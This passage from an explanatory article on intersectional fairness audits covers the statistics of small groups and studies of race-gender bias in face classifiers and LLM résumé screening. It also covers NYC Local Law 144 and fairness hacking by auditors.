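On COMPAS, the ordinary penalty fell just short of the target, with a reduction of 49%. SAFER did better everywhere, but the difference was substantial only on Adult, where each group had an average of about 20 training records, only 5 of them with a high income. Fairness still raised the log loss on Adult, which was 0.334 for a model with no fairness penalty in a smaller set of runs.

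The German credit data are the clearest example of why noise matters. An ordinary model had almost no gaps there that a test could confirm. SAFER kept its log loss at about 0.53 even with a strong fairness penalty. Without the allowance for chance, the same penalty closed gaps that may never have existed and raised the log loss to about 0.69, no better than giving everyone the same probability.

SAFER often fails to confirm real gaps in small groups. In a simulation with a true gap of 15 points, the test confirmed the gap in 9% of runs when the group had 5 people with the property, in about half of runs with 30, and in 95% with 120. The paper acknowledges this weakness and recommends treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved and publishing the raw gaps, intervals and group sizes with the score.

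Like the optimist's test, the score gives companies a reason not to collect more data, because more data about a badly treated group can raise that group's excess above zero. A company could also lower its average by adding hundreds of tiny groups, nearly all of which would score zero, so the list of groups has to be set before anyone computes the score.

### Borrowing strength from related groups

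Six Hispanic women over 80 are too few to test alone, but the data also include many other women, Hispanic patients and people over 80. *Partial pooling* uses those related groups to improve the estimate for the six.

Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression. It predicts a group's error rate from its gender, age and race, and it includes a term for every combination of them, so it can match each group's own figure exactly if the data support it. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the terms small unless there is good evidence for them. This makes the estimates slightly biased but much less noisy, and the trade is worth making because

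$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

In the simplest version of partial pooling, the estimate is a weighted average of the group's own rate and the rate that related groups predict. The weight on the group's own rate is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_G}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single person's outcome and $\tau$ is how far groups typically depart from the prediction. A large group mostly keeps its own rate, and a small group moves towards the prediction.

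The method assumes that most groups' results are close to what their separate attributes predict. Crenshaw's main concern was that this could be false for Black women. In the earlier purely intersectional example, an employer hires 60% of white men, Black men and white women but only 40% of Black women. The results for the other three groups predict 60% for Black women. If the tester assumes that groups typically differ from the prediction by 5 percentage points, the estimate for Black women depends on how many of them there are.

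| Black women in the data | Weight on their own rate | Estimated hiring rate | Estimated disadvantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6% | 58.8% | 1.2 points |
| 60 | 38% | 52.3% | 7.7 points |
| 600 | 86% | 42.8% | 17.2 points |

With 6 women, pooling hides almost all of a real 20-point disadvantage. A tester who looked at the 6 women alone would also have learned little, but might at least have noticed how little evidence there was. Pooled estimates should therefore come with intervals, which Herlihy and colleagues provide.

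The regression method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups, and more accurate than several other pooling methods. It can also test whether adding combinations of attributes makes the regression fit noticeably better. If it does, the combined disadvantage is more than the sum of the separate ones. The regression can also include harmless explanations for a gap, such as the properties of the recordings in a test of speech recognition. With few people in the crossed groups, however, these checks will miss many real interactions.

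### How much data multicalibration needs

According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number of people needed for multicalibration depends only weakly on the number of groups. It grows at most like $\varepsilon^{-3}\log|\mathcal{G}|$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this bound. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

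The proof that no method can do better uses about $1/\varepsilon$ types of people, whose true rates rise in small steps. The groups are a fairly small set, chosen so that a score must get nearly every rate right to be multicalibrated. Estimating one rate to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ people, and there are about $1/\varepsilon$ rates to estimate, so the total is about $1/\varepsilon^3$ people.

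For a short, fixed list of groups, the number of samples needed falls back to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The developer can score each person with the average outcome among people who belong to exactly the same groups, and a list of $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups has at most $2^{|\mathcal{G}|}$ such combinations. For race and gender this takes little data, but the scores are crude because they ignore everything else about a person. With 20 overlapping groups there could be over a million combinations, which makes the method impractical.

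These results also weight each group's error by its share of the population. Suppose a hospital wants scores for a group that makes up 1% of its patients to be off by no more than 5 percentage points on average. The permitted error $\varepsilon$ is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is 8 billion. This is not an actual sample size, because the formula describes how the requirement grows and leaves out constants. But it shows that a guarantee covering a million groups may be very weak for a small one. The hospital would do better to measure calibration directly within the groups it cares about most, using patients it did not use for training.

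Predicting more about each person takes more data. A hospital planning its beds may want to know a patient's expected length of stay, how variable that stay is, and how likely a very long one is. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) proved that predicting $k$ linked quantities of this kind with error $\varepsilon$ requires data on about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ people. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data for two quantities and 32 times as much for three.

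Sometimes no prediction of variability alone can be multicalibrated, though it would take less work than predicting the expected stay as well. Suppose one type of patient always stays one day and another always stays two. The variance is zero within each type, so the score must be zero for both. But stays vary across all patients, with a variance of ¼ if the types are equally common, so a score of zero is wrong for patients as a whole. If the hospital also predicts the expected stay, the two types get different predictions and the conflict disappears.

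### What to do with a group that is too small

| Option | What it offers | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge it with other groups | A group large enough to test | The average can hide the people the tester was worried about |
| Pool it with related groups | A less noisy estimate for the group itself | It understates disadvantages specific to the combination |
| Collect more data | Better evidence with no extra assumptions | Cost, privacy, and sometimes there is nobody left to sample |
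| Report the uncertainty | An honest account of what the data can show | It leaves the question open |

Merging a small group with others is usually the worst option. If a model is 40% accurate for 20 people and 80% accurate for 80 others, its accuracy for the merged group of 100 is 72%, which looks acceptable. Merging makes more sense when the tester has reason to expect the groups to be treated similarly, as with two neighbouring age bands, than when the tester puts everyone left over into "other". Leaving small groups out, as New York City lets auditors do with groups below 2% of the data, gives them no protection.

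Collecting more data is the best option when it is feasible, but random sampling is an inefficient way to do it. At the rate in the diabetes data, finding 661 Hispanic women over 80 would take about 550,000 randomly chosen patients. A tester who looks specifically for such women needs only the 661, and can weight them down to their true share when computing figures for all patients. This costs money, and the women may have good reasons not to want their records in another dataset.

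Pooling is a reasonable stopgap while testers collect more data, as long as they publish the group's own figure next to the pooled one. If the two differ greatly, the group should be the first priority for new data. Testers should always report the interval, the number of people and the smallest gap that the test could have detected. Otherwise readers may take "no significant disparity" to mean that the group is treated well.

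An employer may have only ever had 12 applicants from a group, so no more data exist. The tester can still say exactly what happened to those 12 people, because sampling error only matters for conclusions about how the employer would treat others. When a group is too small for statistics, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using other evidence, such as which features the model uses, how they relate to race or gender, and what the organisation's documents show about its practices. A rule that screens out applicants for wearing a headscarf can be enough to establish discrimination, even against a group of three people.

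## What audits find when groups are crossed

Researchers who test hiring software can often avoid the problem of small groups by inventing applicants. They put a Black woman's name and then a white man's name on the same résumé, and repeat this thousands of times. Researchers can use these experiments, along with audits that use photographs or real applications, to study how often crossing race with gender changes the verdict on a real system. In some of them, crossing reveals a disadvantage that doesn't appear in the figures for race or gender alone, while in others an auditor could have predicted the crossed result by adding up the separate ones.

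### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made crossed audits well known with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. The standard test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They grouped the faces by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, because racial categories differ between countries. The table gives error rates in per cent.

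| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Comparing results by gender alone or by skin type alone would have exposed large gaps in all three programs. Crossing the two showed how badly the programs served darker-skinned women. Face++ and IBM each misclassified about a third of them as men. For Face++, the figures for skin type alone would also have been misleading about darker-skinned men, because the program did as well on them as on lighter-skinned men, and nearly all its errors on darker-skinned faces were on women.

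Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second round of tests in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Public criticism probably pushed the three companies in the first audit to improve, but it seems to have had less effect on their competitors. Also in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a different task, determining whether two photographs show the same person. When the programs searched a database of police photographs, false matches were more common for Black women.

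### Black men at the bottom

Many recent audits test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because employers have begun to use them to screen applicants. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn education, experience and skills, and gave each a name typical of a particular race and gender. Five models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

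An earlier version of the study (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The table compares each group with white men who have similar résumés. The last column assumes the employer accepts everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

| | Difference in score | Difference in chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
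| White women | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average. Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than white applicants, a gap that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level even with so many résumés. The racial gap was small because the model scored Black men 0.30 points below white men and Black women 0.16 points above white women, and these differences nearly cancelled out. An auditor who checked race alone would probably have concluded that the model had almost no racial bias. Black women scored highest of the four groups, although *DeGraffenreid* and *Gender Shades* might have suggested that they would score lowest.

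The gaps are small. If the four groups were equally large, the acceptance rate for Black men would be about 91% of the rate for Black women, well above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. Crossing race and gender therefore changes which group appears to be at a disadvantage, but not whether the decisions pass that rule.

The penalty for Black men may also appear in fewer models than the advantage for women. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary for the development economics website VoxDev, reports that all five models favoured women. It attributes the penalty for Black men to "most" models in one place and to all five in another, while the abstract of the published article refers to "many".

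Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, also found that Black men fared worst. They tested three models that convert documents into lists of numbers, which are used to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They added names to 554 real résumés and checked which ones ranked in the top 10% for 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Each comparison between groups therefore consisted of 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. The table shows in how many tests the models selected one group significantly more often than the other.

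| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | 52% | 11% |
| White men and white women | 19% | 26% |
| Black men and Black women | 15% | 67% |
| White women and Black women | 48% | 26% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |

Within each race, the models preferred women more often, even though men seem to have the advantage in the first row. This is consistent with the averaging argument, which applies to rates for a fixed set of people. These percentages count tests, and each test selects the top 10% of a different pool. An employer who saw only the first row might raise women's scores, which would push Black men even further down.

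The racial result depends heavily on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan first used white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names, the results favored Black names in 52% of tests and white names in 22%.

### Newer models, reported one attribute at a time

The direction of bias has changed in newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They asked each model whether applicants should get a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose white names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up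 to 3.0 points.

Gao and colleagues tested gender on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5 chose men 1.9 points more often, while ten of the other 12 models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. An and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-3.5, possibly because they asked the model for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. Even the direction of a gap may therefore depend on how researchers ask the question.

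Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender, but they report only the gap by race and the gap by gender. One of the models they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, has no significant gap on either attribute. The published figures do not show whether it treats all four groups alike or favours two and disfavours the other two, as in the gerrymandering example.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, has the same problem. The researchers took real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and created eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. But the researchers estimated these effects with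 a formula that adds a race effect to a gender effect, so it cannot detect a disadvantage that only one combination suffers.

How applicants are grouped could matter in court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If such software behaved like GPT-3.5 in the *PNAS Nexus* study, the average for all Black applicants would combine the men's disadvantage with the women's advantage, and a claim on behalf of the whole group might fail for lack of a gap.

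### When crossing adds little

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) crossed more attributes than the studies above. Eighteen models rated fictional applicants for a loan, a job and a flat on a scale from 0 to 100. The applicants varied in gender, race, age, citizenship and whether they had a degree. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times per task, which produced 17,280 ratings.

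When the ratings were grouped by gender, race and education, white men without degrees had the lowest average on all three tasks, and Black women with degrees had the highest. Chupilkin argues that broad comparisons by race or gender can obscure the position of white men without degrees. However, the separate effects of gender, race and education predict the gap between the two groups almost perfectly.

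| | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black applicants | Advantage for degree holders | Sum | Actual gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 3.01 | 2.94 |
| Job | 0.37 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 3.64 | 3.66 |
| Flat | 0.72 | 1.62 | 1.22 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

An auditor who measured each attribute separately would have known which group was at the bottom and by how much. But the auditor would have needed to include education, which most audits leave out. So in this case the choice of attributes mattered more than crossing them.

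White men without degrees came last in only 30 of the 54 combinations of model and task, so the pattern is not universal. The prompts also stated each applicant's race and gender outright, and a model may behave differently when it has to infer them from a name on a résumé.

Audits that cross race and gender sometimes find almost no difference between groups, although names still affect what happens to individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés, changing only the applicant's name. The names represented eight groups: white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Average summary length differed by less than one word between groups, and average positivity differed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

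Each summary ended with a sentence on how well the applicant suited the job. Changing the name substantially changed that sentence in a small share of cases, and it also changed some of the hiring decisions another language model made from the summaries. The changes went in both directions for every group, so they cancelled out in the averages. The system could therefore pass a group audit however applicants were divided by race and gender, yet an applicant might still lose an interview because of her name. That would violate Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should receive similar treatment.

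*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) likewise found no consistent direction of bias. It compared résumés with names from six race-gender groups to the same résumés without a name, on several AI platforms. On one résumé from an underqualified applicant, a version of Google's Gemini gave all six groups lower ratings than the nameless résumé. Here the disadvantage came from having a name at all, so a comparison among the six groups could have missed it.

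*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which ties and the order of the candidates had effects similar in size to the demographic gaps. It also describes mixed results from India. In one study, language models shortlisted more applicants with dominant-caste names. In another, swapping names associated with different castes, genders and regions in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

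### An audit of real applicants

Experiments with invented names isolate the effect of the name but give little evidence about who gets selected from a real pool. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs to compare Match Score, a hiring model, with nine general-purpose language models. Its authors work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median. The *impact ratio* is the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, and the four-fifths rule requires it to be at least 0.8.

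| | By gender | By race | Crossed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

All nine language models pass by gender and fail on the crossed groups (the table omits three of the models). Eight also fail by race, so an auditor who checked gender and race separately would have missed only DeepSeek R1's failure.

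For several models, the ratio by race and gender is much lower than the ratio by race alone. Part of the difference may be chance, since crossing raises the number of groups from seven to 14. The researchers removed names and other personal details from the résumés, so the gaps come from the rest of the text and may partly reflect real differences in experience.

In the o3-mini row, the crossed ratio is higher than the ratio by race, which could not happen if every candidate belonged to one racial group and one gender. Some candidates probably declared their race or their gender but not both, so they count in one of the single-attribute comparisons but not in the crossed one. With Match Score, for example, 59.9% of all men were selected, but at least 62.4% of the men in every racial group were, so men who did not state their race must have been selected at a lower rate. An audit that reports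 only the crossed groups could therefore miss people whom a single-attribute comparison includes.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires some employers to publish crossed comparisons. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has applied to employers who use certain automated tools to make or heavily influence hiring and promotion decisions. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year and publish a summary. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two. Auditors may not guess missing information, so applicants who do not report their race or gender are left out of any comparison that uses it.

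The law sets no threshold for passing an audit. Gaebler and colleagues point out that it requires no further action when an audit finds a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

New York City's rules let an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must give a reason and still publish the category's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by an auditing company, lists groups that make up less than 2% of the city's population, so these groups would often fall below the limit.

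A percentage is a poor way to decide whether a group is too small to test. Suppose a racial group makes up 3% of 100,000 applicants and half its members are women. The auditor must include the group in the comparison by race but may leave out both its women and its men in the crossed comparison, although there are 1,500 of each. With 200 applicants, the auditor must include a category of five people, which is too few for the ratio to be very informative. The current limit is most likely to remove crossed categories. A minimum number of people would make more sense.

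Few employers appear to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search for them soon after the law took effect. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the search covered 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices telling applicants about the tools. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report claims that more than 98% of those companies use such tools. An employer without a published audit has not necessarily broken the law, because its tools may fall outside the definition.

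Most of the audits in the first search met the four-fifths threshold. The researchers suspected that employers were publishing good results and withholding bad ones, partly because lawyers might consider it less risky to ignore the law than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. If so, the published audits cannot show how often hiring tools fail, or how often crossing race with gender changes whether they pass.

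Enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency responsible for the law had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which expects it to become stricter.

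### Choosing the groups that pass

In their 2024 paper "Fairness Hacking", Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff use the term for picking the comparison that makes a system look fair, much as researchers might try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want. An auditor can add or drop protected attributes until the system passes, or keep the attributes and try different fairness measures until the system satisfies one. The paper demonstrates both methods on real datasets.

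In the Eightfold figures, GPT-4o falls below the four-fifths threshold by race because of one group, Native Americans, whose selection rate is 77% of the rate for Asian candidates. If they made up less than 2% of the candidates, New York's rule would let an auditor leave them out. The lowest ratio would then be 0.84 by race and 0.81 for the crossed groups, and GPT-4o would meet the threshold on every comparison. Leaving them out might be statistically reasonable, since the original ratio by race, 0.774, has a margin of error of ±0.071.

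In the same paper, Anzenberg and colleagues also handle the results for Native American men differently across models. For GPT-4o, they report a crossed ratio of 0.773, which is the ratio for Native American men. For Match Score, they report a minimum of 0.906, which is the ratio for Black men, although their detailed results give 0.897 for Native American men. This may be an oversight, and Match Score passes either way. But if they had also left Native American men out of the GPT-4o figure, its crossed ratio would have been 0.81, which passes.

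Auditors can register the groups and measures before seeing the results, a safeguard Meding and Hagendorff borrow from efforts to prevent selective reporting in science. Vohra and Ravikiran registered their audit in advance. Registration works best when someone other than the vendor keeps the record and failed audits must be published too. Otherwise, a company can commission several audits and release only the best.

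Auditors can also publish the results under every reasonable choice. Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern propose this in *One Model Many Scores* (2024) and show that different ways of evaluating the same model can give very different fairness scores. For a hiring tool, the auditor could report the impact ratio by gender, by race and for the crossed groups, each with and without the smallest categories. A reader could then see whether the verdict depends on one of these choices. This is harder to manipulate than a single number, although somebody still has to decide which choices are reasonable.

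Explanations of a model's decisions are not a reliable alternative to an audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes research in which developers made discriminatory models appear to rely on harmless factors when examined with two popular explanation methods. It also describes *fairwashing*, in which a developer builds a stand-in model that looks fair and uses it to explain the real model's decisions.

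### Differences within racial categories in emergency medicine

Even an audit that publishes every comparison cannot show differences between groups that its data combine. US hospitals often record both Chinese and Indian patients as "Asian". In *Coarse Race Data Conceals Disparities in Clinical Risk Score Performance* (2023), Rajiv Movva and colleagues used about 418,000 emergency department visits for which the hospital had recorded race in more detail. They divided the patients into 26 groups and tested five risk scores, which predict outcomes such as hospital admission.

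The scores' performance varied significantly among groups within the same broad racial category, often more than it varied between the broad categories. The groups also differed in how often the outcomes occurred, in patients' characteristics, and in how well those characteristics predicted the outcomes.

Movva and colleagues recommend that hospitals collect and release detailed racial data. Crossing 26 groups with gender would give 52 groups, some too small to test reliably. But an audit that crossed only the broad categories with gender would have put Chinese and Indian women in the same group, and could have missed a risk score that worked well for one and badly for the other.
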